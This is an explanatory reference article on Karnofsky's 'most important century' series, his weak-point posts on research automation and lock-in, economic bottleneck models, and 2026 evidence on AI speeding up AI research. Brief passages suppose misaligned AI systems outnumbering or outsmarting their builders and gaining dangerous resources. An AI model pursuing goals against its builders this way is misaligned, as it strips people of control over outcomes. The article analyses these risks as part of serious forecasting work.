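# Holden Karnofsky's posts on the weak points of his "most important century" argument

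## The "most important century" argument and the two posts on its weak points

Holden Karnofsky's "most important century" argument is that the 21st century could matter more for humanity than any other. He argues that AI developed this century could speed up science and technology enough to bring about a deeply unfamiliar future far sooner than most people imagine, and that people alive now still have a chance to affect how it goes. Karnofsky presented the argument in a series of posts on his blog, Cold Takes, in 2021. That autumn, after readers had responded, he published two more posts on the steps he thought he had supported least, one about the near-total automation of research and one about the idea that future societies could stay fixed for billions of years.

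### Why Karnofsky wrote the series

Karnofsky spent the first part of his career on global poverty. In 2007 he co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities with strong evidence behind them, and in 2014 he co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy had recommended over $1 billion in grants by August 2021, when he was interviewed about the series by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that has Open Philanthropy as one of its biggest funders. He had just begun sharing the role of CEO with Alexander Berger. Berger took charge of global health and wellbeing, while Karnofsky kept the work aimed at the very long-run future, including grants on pandemics and on risks from advanced AI. Karnofsky conceded in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO* that some key premises of that work probably won't become clear for decades. A funder of such work learns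 slowly from results and has to rely heavily on the argument.

Open Philanthropy spent large sums on long-run causes, though most of its money went elsewhere. Karnofsky and Berger reported in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* that it had recommended over $400 million in grants in 2021, and they announced $300 million in support for GiveWell's recommendations. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that long-run causes received tens of millions of dollars a year and that far more capital was available. He thought people who shared his team's view of the world were in short supply, and he hoped a readable statement of that view would help.

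He also worried that his own team was making big decisions based on a belief that existed mostly in conversations, on whiteboards and in circulating Google Docs, where sceptics couldn't examine it. He called that "very unhealthy". To fix this, Open Philanthropy had a Worldview Investigations team document the beliefs behind its priorities. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalls that an early summary of the hypotheses the team was investigating was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." The team produced long technical reports, but nobody had written down how they fitted together. Karnofsky wrote the series to explain this, in eleven posts between 13 July and 15 September 2021.

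On his summary page, Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*, Karnofsky says he aims to draw more attention to the thesis, or else to get more chances "to be criticized and change my mind". He claims almost no originality there, and credits much of his thinking to Carl Shulman, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. In the collected edition, Cold Takes' *The Most Important Century*, he writes that there is no expert consensus for or against his claims, because no field of experts studies these questions.

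In the interview, Karnofsky said his team thought the chance of living in the most important century was really good. He was not sure that a 0.1% chance would justify much of the same work. A weak step in the argument therefore matters more to him than to someone who thinks a 0.1% chance is enough.

### The chain of claims

Put in the order in which the events would happen, the argument has five links:

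1. AI that can do everything humans do to advance science and technology is likely enough this century to take seriously. Karnofsky calls it PASTA, for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement.
2. PASTA would restore a feedback loop in which ideas create resources, resources create more minds, and more minds have more ideas.
3. Explosive growth would follow, in the economy and in technology.
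4. The result would be a world in which humans as we know them are no longer the main force in events.
5. That world may be stable for billions of years.

PASTA can be one system or a collection of them, and it need not come from a single training run. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky says he chose the term partly to avoid bringing in debates over "artificial general intelligence", since his argument needs only something narrower. He expected PASTA to emerge gradually from ordinary machine learning, in which a system improves by trial and error. Some AIs might learn to write papers or design manufacturing processes, others to judge whether a paper is original or contains errors, and "manager" AIs to allocate the work. Eventually, a set of them could together do every part of research that had needed a human.

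His dates are for "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, as the Industrial Revolution did. He concentrates on one version of it, PASTA. He bases the dates mainly on his colleague Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" framework, which estimates when it will be affordable to train AI models on scales derived from the human brain and from evolution. Karnofsky accepts that the framework treats computing power as the only major obstacle, and that there are probably others. He uses the framework to set bounds on his estimates, and in Cold Takes he also says how far someone could depart from each estimate before he would have trouble understanding their reasoning.

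| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's 2021 estimate | Range he could sympathise with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | about 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about two in three | one in three to 90% |

These numbers involve a good deal of judgement. Karnofsky would be "at least mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060, which on most topics he would translate into a 60-65% chance. He lowered the figure to 50% here because he thought so large a claim carried some burden of proof.

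According to Karnofsky, the feedback loop in link 2 is how the economy worked for most of history. More food fed more people, more people had more ideas, and some of the ideas produced more food. The loop broke a couple of hundred years ago, when extra resources began to make people richer without increasing their number. Since then, innovation has depended on a slowly growing supply of human minds. PASTA would add minds of another kind, AI systems that could copy themselves, run at different speeds and work on better and cheaper successors. AI systems of 2021 contributed to innovation but didn't restart the loop, because they could do only some of what it takes to have new ideas and get themselves copied more efficiently.

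For link 3, Karnofsky draws on both growth theory and history. In the series summary, he writes that in standard growth models, a technology that fully automated innovation would send productivity to infinity this century. He qualifies this in a footnote in the collected edition, where he says that most models predict explosive growth when machines take over both research and the production of goods, and that he thinks research alone would suffice. On the history, he considers the last few thousand years a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth, while others see separate "growth modes" (before farming, after farming, after industry), each with its own pace. If they are right, he says, his case is somewhat weaker but broadly the same, since a faster mode could follow the current one. He adds that today's growth rate can't last forever in any case, because after about 8,200 years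 of 2% annual growth, the economy would need to be several times the size of today's world economy for every atom in the galaxy.

Karnofsky's preferred illustration of a world in which humans are no longer the main force is digital people. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, he asks readers to picture a computer simulation of a particular person, living in a virtual environment and reacting to everything in it just as that person would. Such a person could interact with the real world and do most jobs. Unlike the original, they could make copies of themselves, perhaps run thousands or millions of times faster, and live anywhere a computer can run, including in space. A digital person stuck on a problem could make hundreds of copies to try different approaches, and keep the most successful.

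The argument depends less on digital people than their prominence in the series suggests. Karnofsky says that any technology that could duplicate minds and give extreme control over experience would have similar effects, and that he chose digital people because they are easy to imagine. He assumes that they would be conscious. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he supports this with a thought experiment from the philosopher David Chalmers, in which one neuron in a person's brain is replaced with a device that fires in exactly the same way. The person notices nothing, and the replacements continue until no neurons are left. Karnofsky considers it more likely than not that digital people would be conscious, and says that only some of his conclusions would change if they were not.

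Link 4 could also come true without digital people, if PASTA systems were misaligned, meaning that they pursued objectives that don't fit with human ones, and outnumbered or outsmarted the humans who built them. Karnofsky takes no position on whether the future he describes would be good or bad. Link 5, the claim of lasting stability or "lock-in", rests largely on the idea that software doesn't have to age and that whoever controls a virtual environment could control what changes in it.

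Karnofsky presents the links in a different order in his posts. He starts with the galaxy, arguing that humanity's descendants will probably be able to settle it one day and that nobody else seems to have done so yet. He turns to AI and dates later. He chose this order partly because the wildness of the claim had kept him sceptical for years, so he tries to show that the alternatives are wild too. Even if expansion into space begins 100,000 years from now, the delay would be less than a pixel wide on a chart of the galaxy's history, and people alive today would still live near the very beginning of the expansion. This is a fair reply to anyone who rejects the conclusion only because it sounds grandiose, but it doesn't show that the change will come this century. Karnofsky grants that the slower view is less urgent for people now living, so the urgency has to come from links 1 to 3.

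### Two meanings of "most important century"

In an appendix to the collected edition, Karnofsky separates two things the phrase could mean.

The more modest meaning is that this is the most important century **for humanity**, because it is the last chance for humans as we know them to shape the handover to whatever comes next. This claim requires links 1 to 4 but not link 5. Karnofsky puts its probability at 50% or more if something like PASTA arrives this century. He anticipates the objection that people in earlier centuries also shaped the future, and replies that the effects of their actions were highly chaotic and unpredictable compared with those of actions taken close to the handover.

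The higher-stakes meaning is that this is the most important century **for all intelligent life in the galaxy**, because people now could influence stable civilisations that fill the galaxy for billions of years. This claim depends on all five links, and on enough of the locking-in happening before the century ends. Karnofsky gives it at least a 25% chance, again if something like PASTA arrives.

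Both figures are rough, as he says. Multiplying them by his two-in-three chance of transformative AI by 2100 gives at least one in three for the humanity meaning and one in six for the galactic one. The drop from 50% to 25% also shows that he put link 5 at roughly even odds if the handover happens.

Karnofsky chose the phrase "most important century" mainly as a wake-up call. He wrote that he would still consider the series importantly right if the general picture were right but the title were wrong, for example because something even more remarkable happens five billion years from now.

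### The posts of October and November 2021

Karnofsky published *Weak point in "most important century": full automation* on 28 October 2021, six weeks after the last of the eleven main posts, and *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* on 11 November. Both are short for the series. The index on his blog, Cold Takes, lists the automation post as a four-minute read and the lock-in post as an eleven-minute read, compared with 21 minutes for the main post on biological anchors.

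Karnofsky wrote that he had received "some reactions and criticisms", so he thought it would be good to cover what he saw as the weakest points in the series.

The automation post is about link 2. If AI could do almost all of the work of research but not quite all, the remainder might hold back the whole process, and the feedback loop might never start. This doubt also affects link 1, because the more complete the automation has to be, the more demanding Karnofsky's forecast is. Without the loop, there is also no explosive growth to bring about links 3 to 5, which puts both meanings of "most important century" in doubt.

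The lock-in post is only about link 5. If future societies keep changing unpredictably, the galactic meaning of "most important century" loses its main support, but the humanity meaning is unaffected. Karnofsky therefore calls the thin treatment of lock-in the less important of the two problems.

Neither post revisits the dates in the table above. Karnofsky returned to them a week later, on 18 November, in a post for sceptical readers on how he had used the biological anchors framework.

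In the collected PDF, all three are appendices. The two weak-point posts come first among the seven, on pages 171 and 174. Karnofsky also lists both in the opening roadmap, where he says he could have done more on each problem.

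## First weak point: whether AI could automate all of research

In the automation post, Karnofsky imagines an AI that could do 99% of what scientific and technological progress requires. Such an AI might propose experiments but be unable to run them, or run them and then have to wait for regulators to approve the results. The remaining 1% could become a bottleneck for everything else.

He adds that progress might still be slow even if AI could do all the work humans now do, because some experiments can't be sped up. If a drug trial has to follow patients for five years, analyzing the results faster will save little time.

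The objection also affects Karnofsky's forecasts. The series cites a survey that asked experts when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Machines that literally met that description would be enough for a productivity explosion. But he suspects that some respondents had a slightly weaker AI in mind, or one that matched human intellect but couldn't do certain jobs because people didn't instinctively trust it. If so, they were forecasting something almost as capable as PASTA, the research-automating AI in his argument, but with far less impact. He doesn't estimate how much later PASTA would come.

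### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky calls all of this "about right as stated". He says humans could keep some tasks, but only a small and limited set. He also admits that he never spelled out how AI could quickly do each research activity, including running experiments and waiting for them to finish.

He replies that the automation could be extreme without covering the whole economy. AI systems might only need to keep improving computers, solar panels, robots for mining and manufacturing, and probes that could build more computers in space, where energy and metal are abundant. Each round of improvement would supply more energy, materials and computing power for the next. This could lead to misaligned AI with access to dangerous amounts of energy and materials. It could also lead to digital people, but the AI systems would then also need to do much of neuroscience through virtual experiments,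 learn far faster from real ones, or find some other route.

This narrows what AI has to automate, but the work inside the loop still has to be almost completely automatic. Computers, panels, robots and probes are physical, so somebody or something has to dig up the ore, test the designs and get permission to launch. The doubts about experiments and regulators therefore still apply on a smaller scale, and Karnofsky doesn't go through them one by one.

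Karnofsky expects further scrutiny to support his view. His confidence comes partly from the small loop and partly from a method he has used before to guess at conclusions before doing the research. He talks to a lot of people and judges how informed they are and how much sense they make. He grants that this is less reliable than a detailed account of which activities AI can automate. Readers who weren't in those conversations also can't easily check his judgment.

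### Patel's challenge

In an interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Karnofsky told Dwarkesh Patel that bottlenecks were "the single best criticism" of his thesis and the one he would most like to look into. He still thought that AI systems with human-like reasoning would get round most of them, because a massive population of thinkers would be looking for ways to do it. With enough energy and computing power, for example, they could probably simulate many of the experiments they needed.

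Patel objected that energy and AI are probably the hardest fields to automate, since humanity has only recently made progress in them. Karnofsky answered that the hardest jobs to automate may be the ones where intelligence isn't the obstacle. People might not want an AI to make a business deal with them or care for them when they are sick, and regulations protect teachers and doctors. Lab scientists depend less on such acceptance, so AI might take over their jobs first.

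Karnofsky's answer about trust is reasonable, but it barely addresses Patel's question, which was whether the research itself would be hard. Karnofsky also says that taking the cap off a bottle of water might be among the hardest tasks to automate, because robotics has not kept up with software. He doesn't expect such tasks to slow research much, but the example counts against the loop in his post, which relies on robots that can mine and manufacture.

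### How far 99% automation could go

How much a bottleneck matters depends on whether more of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. The following example is this reference's own, not Karnofsky's. Suppose that a share *b* of the work in research stays at human speed, and the rest becomes instant. The most that output can rise is then

*b*^(−*s*/(1−*s*)) times,

where *s*, which is below 1, measures how easily tasks substitute for one another. Economists call it the elasticity of substitution. When *s* is close to 0, extra work on one task does almost nothing to make up for a lack of another. As *s* approaches 1, the ceiling rises without limit. The share *b* is a share of costs before the automation, and "output" here means the amount of new knowledge per year, so the ceiling applies to the pace of research.

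| Share of work left at human speed | Ceiling if *s* = 0.25 | Ceiling if *s* = 0.3 | Ceiling if *s* = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2.2 times | 2.7 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 4.6 times | 7.2 times | 100 times |
| 0.1% | 10 times | 19 times | 1,000 times |

With 99% of the work automated, a century of research could take a year, or a decade of research could take a little over two years, depending on *s*. Automating 90% of the work with *s* at 0.5 allows a bigger speed-up than automating 99% with *s* at 0.3.

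The table assumes that no workers move to the remaining tasks. If everyone who used to do the other 99% could do the last 1% equally well, there would be 100 times as much labour on it, and the ceilings in the middle row would be 100 times higher. Extra workers would help if the remaining task were handling lab equipment, but would do very little if it were waiting for a trial to finish. Karnofsky would need to list the tasks in the last 1% to show how they would affect progress, and he admits he didn't provide such a detailed list.

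### Economists on "weak links"

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) derive the same formula for the whole economy, with *s* at 0.3. They call the slow tasks "weak links". They estimate that software makes up about 2% of US GDP, and that infinite productivity in all the tasks it now performs would raise GDP by less than 2%. They then suppose that AI does the same for cognitive work worth a third of GDP. This would raise GDP by just under a fifth, because the tasks that make up the other two-thirds would still limit output.

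In their fuller model, automation spreads as new ideas improve machines, the machines take over more tasks, and this leads to more ideas. When the economists fit the model to the history of US private business, growth rises slowly, reaching only 2.5% a year by 2075. They also try a version in which machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 (which is how an explosion appears in the model), unless some essential tasks always need people.

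The paper is a preliminary draft, so its numbers may change. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply from July, cites 13% growth by 2040 for the fastest scenario. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, because the blogger thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

Jones and Tonetti's results agree with Karnofsky's post that full automation leads to explosive growth and that almost-full automation can fall well short of it. But their model can't be used to test his reply, because it treats the automation of research and of ordinary production as a single process. This rules out his small loop, in which research races ahead while the rest of the economy lags. Their value for *s* also describes tasks across the economy, and research may be more or less flexible than that.

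*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) gives an example closer to research. Computers can invert matrices very quickly, but humans must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones thinks growth won't accelerate until the vast majority of such weak links are gone.

Other economic models are more favorable to Karnofsky's argument. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, estimate about even odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100. In one of their models, output is *AK*^β, where *A* is technology and *K* is capital, including machines that do people's work. Investment can increase both. Ideas get harder to find as technology advances, but with a standard estimate of how quickly this happens, growth still explodes if β is above 0.68. Roughly speaking, fixed inputs such as land could account for up to about a third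 of production without preventing explosive growth.

That model has no weak links because it assumes AI that can stand in for human labour. Karnofsky's objection is about whether such AI will exist, so the result doesn't address it. Erdil and Besiroglu consider bottlenecks in land, energy and capital, and give them as a reason not to be confident. They complain, fairly, that people who raise such limits rarely say how much growth the limits would allow. Open Philanthropy supported their work.

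Bottlenecks may also matter less if AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks. The literature survey in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can be explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The simpler formula above gives a sense of the speed needed. If *s* is 0.5, the ceiling doubles each time the remaining share of work halves, but if *s* is 0.25, the share has to shrink to an eighth of its size for each doubling.

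### A loop of software alone

Researchers at Forethought have studied an even smaller loop than Karnofsky's, in which AI systems improve AI software without extra hardware. Eth and Davidson argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that this loop could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. The loop needs no mines or solar panels, but it does need computing power, or "compute", because AI researchers learn what works by running experiments.

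Tom Davidson addresses that problem in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He uses the formula above, giving compute and thinking equal weight and holding compute fixed. With economists' estimates of *s* from other fields, the formula caps software progress at between 2 and 100 times today's pace, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. The cap is about six times today's pace if *s* is 0.7, an estimate for US manufacturing that critics at Epoch AI had used to argue against such an explosion. Jones and Tonetti's estimate of 0.3 would allow a speed-up of only about a third.

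Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas large numbers of AI researchers would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure only the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers could become smarter and faster too. And as algorithms improve, a lab can run more experiments on the same chips.

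A sceptic could reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter. Davidson answers that the world has been able to run fewer and fewer of those over the past ten years, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of compute, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is his most persuasive point, because it comes from the record of AI research. His claim that a ceiling below ten times is implausible is less well supported, because it draws on his own reasoning and on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, much as Karnofsky's confidence did in 2021.

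Davidson tentatively gives a 10-40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, better software alone will produce the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute in less than a year. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden also consider smaller jumps. They think a software explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. The three-year jump could happen even under some of the lower ceilings in the table.

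The data don't settle how tight the compute bottleneck is. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected figures from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 and fitted two models to them. In the baseline model, researchers and compute can substitute for each other, so compute sets no hard ceiling on progress. In the second model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier models, researchers and compute are complements, so compute does set a ceiling.

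Even a very large software explosion would complete only part of Karnofsky's loop. It would supply the population of AI thinkers he describes to Patel, but those thinkers would still have to design and build the panels, robots and probes.

### Evidence from AI companies in 2026

AI companies have begun to measure how much of their own research AI does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes researchers who run more experiments and contribute code faster. OpenAI expects that as automation progresses, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks, which is very close to Karnofsky's objection. OpenAI adds that compute may matter more as other obstacles shrink.

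Some obstacles have already shrunk. OpenAI's AI agents are good at fixing problems with its research infrastructure, and one team stopped holding office hours for researchers who needed that kind of help. But very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

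OpenAI published a second report in November, subtitled *The jagged frontier*. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they were given in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. These percentages cover only the tasks researchers chose to delegate, not all research, and better choices about what to delegate may explain some of the improvement.

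The results also suggest that AI can struggle with some coding and help with some research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs, but only 25% for writing the code that runs and serves finished models. The Rundown AI reports that the staff OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement. They credited humans with the ideas sampled from the work on GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped to generate key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last. If that researcher is right, AI's weakness at deciding what to test may not last long.

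Mathematics is a useful comparison because it needs no laboratory experiments or regulatory approval. In October, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Someone still has to check any proof that has no formal version, and faster discovery means more proofs to check.

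In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks make AI look far more capable than it is in everyday research. Naam finds that a popular extrapolation from benchmarks overestimates the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by a factor of 33 inside OpenAI and 41 inside Google. An AI that does well on tidy benchmark problems may still leave a lot of messy work to people.

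The most direct evidence on the pace of research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. (Karnofsky had joined Anthropic by August 2025, when he appeared on the Clearer Thinking podcast.) METR measured how quickly the company's models were improving on benchmarks, which is closer to research progress than the number of lines of code written.

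*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

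This is good evidence that partial automation can already speed up AI research, although Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and all of it comes from a field whose experiments run on computers. Solar panels, mines and factories may be much harder to speed up. METR's central estimate is below every ceiling in the table above. If AI research reached more than five times its old pace, the lowest ceilings would begin to look wrong, at least for software.

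## Second weak point: whether a society could be fixed in place for billions of years

Even if AI sped up research as much as Karnofsky expects, the societies that followed might keep changing as unpredictably as today's do. In the lock-in post, Karnofsky admits he had done little to show otherwise. He had discussed the subject mainly in one section of his earlier post on digital people, which he calls "pretty hand-wavy". He had no in-depth technical report to back it up, only informal notes that the physicist Jess Riedel wrote while working at Open Philanthropy.

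In the earlier section, Karnofsky relies mostly on one scenario, in which the government of a community of digital people turns authoritarian. Its leader reprograms the virtual environment to block any change in who holds power, or to reset to an earlier state if such a change begins. An outsider could still hack or destroy the server, but by then it might be light-years from anyone who wanted to. The scenario makes lock-in easy to picture, but it doesn't explain why the leader's rivals would let the leader gain that much control.

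### The argument without lock-in

Before defending lock-in, Karnofsky considers the argument without it. He keeps the other four links but assumes that nothing about the new world is permanent and that billions of years of unpredictable developments lie ahead.

Karnofsky concludes that without lock-in, this would still be the most important century for humanity, though not for all intelligent life in the galaxy. He therefore ranks lock-in below full automation, which both claims depend on. He thinks the series points to a badly neglected issue even without lock-in.

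The ranking seems correct, but removing lock-in weakens the argument more than Karnofsky says. He discounts the influence of earlier centuries because their effects on the future were chaotic. If society never settles, the effects of shaping the handover could be just as hard to trace after a few thousand years. Human extinction is an exception, because it would be permanent even if the surviving world kept changing. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) count it as a lock-in event in *AGI and Lock-in*. So the claim about humanity is stronger if the handover could kill everyone than if the choice is between two societies that would both keep changing.

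### Five sources of change

Many emperors and dictators would have liked to keep their societies the same forever. Karnofsky lists five reasons they failed, all of which he thinks technology could weaken or remove.

The first is ageing and death. Every ruler dies eventually, and a lot changes when power passes to children or allies. Digital people wouldn't have to age, and medicine might prevent ageing in biological people too. The evidence on how much this would matter is mixed. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. It also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, who found that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer, evidently because most lose power in other ways first.

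The population also turns over, and each generation brings new values. Karnofsky considers this "quite a big driver" of dynamism so far. But if nobody died and a region quickly filled up, there would be little room for newcomers. A third obstacle, which he calls "chaos", is that governments can't see or control most of what goes on. But whoever ran the server of a virtual environment could monitor everyone in it, and powerful people could copy themselves to do the enforcing.

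Natural events, such as changes in climate or shortages of resources, are fourth on the list. Finnveden and his co-authors cite an estimate of about 1 in 10,000 for the existential risk from natural disasters this century. If that risk stayed the same every century, the chance of an existential catastrophe over a million years would be about 63%, as calculated here. A lasting society would therefore have to be much hardier than today's. The three argue that an AI civilisation could be, since disease wouldn't affect it and it could use nuclear power or stored energy if dust from an asteroid or volcano blocked the sun.

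The last source of change is the search for improvement. Most governments today want to make life better, which gives them a reason to keep changing things. Karnofsky expects improvement to slow down eventually, and some government might then prefer to keep what it has. The other four items are about what rulers are able to do, but this one is about what they want, so even a government with complete control might still want to change.

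### Copies, errors and drifting values

To keep a society stable for billions of years, technology would have to remove these sources of change almost completely. Karnofsky thinks it could, because a digital society could use error correction. It would keep several copies of anything important and use them to undo unwanted changes.

To use this reference's own figures again, suppose each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted before the next check, and that the copies fail independently. With three copies, the chance that most of them are corrupt is about 0.03%. With five it is about 0.001%, and with eleven it is less than one in two billion. Independence matters because a meteor could destroy every copy in one building. The imagined institution in *AGI and Lock-in* therefore spreads copies across the Earth and later into space.

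Error correction could preserve an AI's data perfectly, but the AI could still change its mind. Riedel (2021), in *Value lock-in notes*, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) with stable goals could lock in those goals permanently. However, the goals might not be stable. An AI running a society has to keep learning, and if its values are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as they seem to be in humans, new experiences could shift them.

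Riedel, Finnveden and Shulman address that problem by suggesting that an institution could restart the original version of an AI whenever it faced a difficult decision. It could brief several copies in different ways and have them compare conclusions. AIs that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more. If an argument kept changing the AIs' values, the institution could stop them from hearing it. In the extreme, it could halt philosophy and technological progress altogether.

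They think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate any internal drift it wanted to, though they can't rule out every cause of drift. They also think it is probably possible for a society to stay stable for a trillion years, setting aside aliens. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because that is compatible with complete stagnation. Karnofsky's claim about the galaxy requires more, since a society that stopped learning too early might never leave Earth.

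### Hanson's objection about competition

Karnofsky makes an exception for competition between societies, which technology may not remove. A government with total control at home could still come under attack from outside. The economist Robin Hanson had raised this objection to the series on his blog, Overcoming Bias, and the two had a brief exchange in the comments. As Karnofsky describes it, Hanson's critique also implies that the population would grow until nearly everyone had to work almost constantly just to survive.

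Karnofsky replies that competition might not last, and gives three ways it could end. The first country to develop PASTA, his term for AI that automates research, might gain so large a lead that nobody could challenge it. The major powers might anticipate this and divide up the galaxy by treaty. Or settlements in space might be so much easier to defend than to attack that nobody would attack them.

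The first of these depends on how fast research can go. Karnofsky says that a lead of a few months could amount to several centuries of progress. For a six-month lead to be worth 300 years, research would have to run about 600 times as fast as it does now. Most of the ceilings calculated earlier for partial automation are far below that. A bottleneck in research, the first weak point, would therefore also make it less likely that an early lead would let one country end competition. A smaller lead might still be enough to win a war, but Karnofsky doesn't make that argument.

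Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, says more about the other two. Two countries could agree to make all their military and police AIs obey a treaty, and each could verify this by examining the other's systems. Such checks would require far better methods of reading an AI's goals than anyone has now. MacAskill concedes that past defensive advantages, such as castles and trench warfare, were temporary because attackers found new weapons. He thinks a defensive advantage could last if it still held once no important technologies were left to invent. Whoever had the most power when space settlement began might then keep it indefinitely.

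*AGI and Lock-in* mostly avoids Hanson's objection. Its central claim assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up an institution and given it the means to defend itself. Such an institution could have loyal AIs run everything it depended on, and could even assign one to watch each person. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks revolutions will always be possible, but it doesn't show that a single institution would come to dominate.

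### Whether groups could be "immortal"

Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* responds to MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. In the passages Hanson quotes, MacAskill argues that AGI could avoid dying by copying itself onto new machines, and that if one value system came to dominate the world, perhaps through conquest, no rivals would be left to dislodge it.

Hanson replies that immortality alone would not give an AI power over others or keep its values fixed. Immortal AIs could compete with one another. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age either, but it stops working properly unless people keep updating it. Hanson therefore thinks MacAskill's argument requires one AI to get far ahead of everyone else, which he considers unlikely. He estimates that even a power that took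 over the Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

A reader commented under the post that firms do "rot", since founders leave and trade secrets leak. If so, firms are a poor example of immortality, but they still support Hanson's conclusion that groups don't stay the same. Other sceptics of lock-in doubt that any group could persist unchanged, with the same level of power, for a very long time. They argue that nobody has ever had much central control over a civilisation's values, and that culture could change those values a great deal even if every AI did what its owners wanted.

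These precedents are weaker evidence than they seem, because no firm has been able to bring back its founder, unchanged, to settle a dispute, whereas an AI institution might do the equivalent every day. Still, Hanson is right that survival and stability are different. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes methods for keeping values stable, but nobody can test them over the periods that matter.

### More chances to lock in

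Being able to lock in a society doesn't mean that anyone will do it. Karnofsky answers that lock-in becomes more likely over time, because a society without it keeps getting new chances to adopt it, and even a few years under a government that wants lock-in could make it permanent.

Lock-in becomes almost certain over enough time only if its chance per century doesn't shrink too quickly. The following figures are this reference's own, not Karnofsky's. At a constant 1% per century, the chance of lock-in within 100 centuries is about 63%, and it approaches certainty over longer periods. If the chance starts at 1% and halves each century, the total chance never exceeds about 2%.

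The chance of lock-in might fall because people get better at stopping would-be dictators, or because settlements spread too far apart for anyone to rule them all. *AGI and Lock-in* replies that if lock-in has become permanently unlikely, something about that society must already be stable. For example, Karnofsky says on the Dwarkesh Podcast that people might want to lock in a rule that no single person can ever have all the power. But a society like that could keep changing in almost every other respect, so it would be misleading to count it as lock-in in Karnofsky's original sense, where a ruler or an ideology stays in place.

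Ten thousand years is also a long time for an argument about the importance of this century. Karnofsky answers that digital people could experience those years much faster. If they ran 1,000 times as fast as humans, they would experience 10,000 years in a decade. Some politics might speed up accordingly, but a threat that depended on building ships or mining metal would not.

His other assumption, that a short period of control can become permanent, gets more support from MacAskill. Leaders who are secure for ten years can use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on, without having to work out at the start how to keep a society stable for billions of years. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

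But the odds at each stage would have to be very good. By this reference's calculation, reaching a billion years would take 27 stages. Leaders with a 90% chance of getting through each stage would have about a 6% chance of getting through them all. At 99% per stage, the overall chance rises to 76%. Each stage is twice as long as the one before, so to keep the odds constant, the leaders would have to halve the yearly risk of losing control from one stage to the next.

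### Three possible futures

Karnofsky divides the long-run future into three types. In the first, governments succeed in locking in what they choose. In the second, governments control everything at home but compete militarily, and the most ambitious, productive and aggressive beings fill most of the galaxy. He sees this as close to Hanson's picture, and treats it as a kind of predictability even though nobody chose the result. The third is "true dynamism", in which important events remain unpredictable, perhaps because people deliberately prevented the other two.

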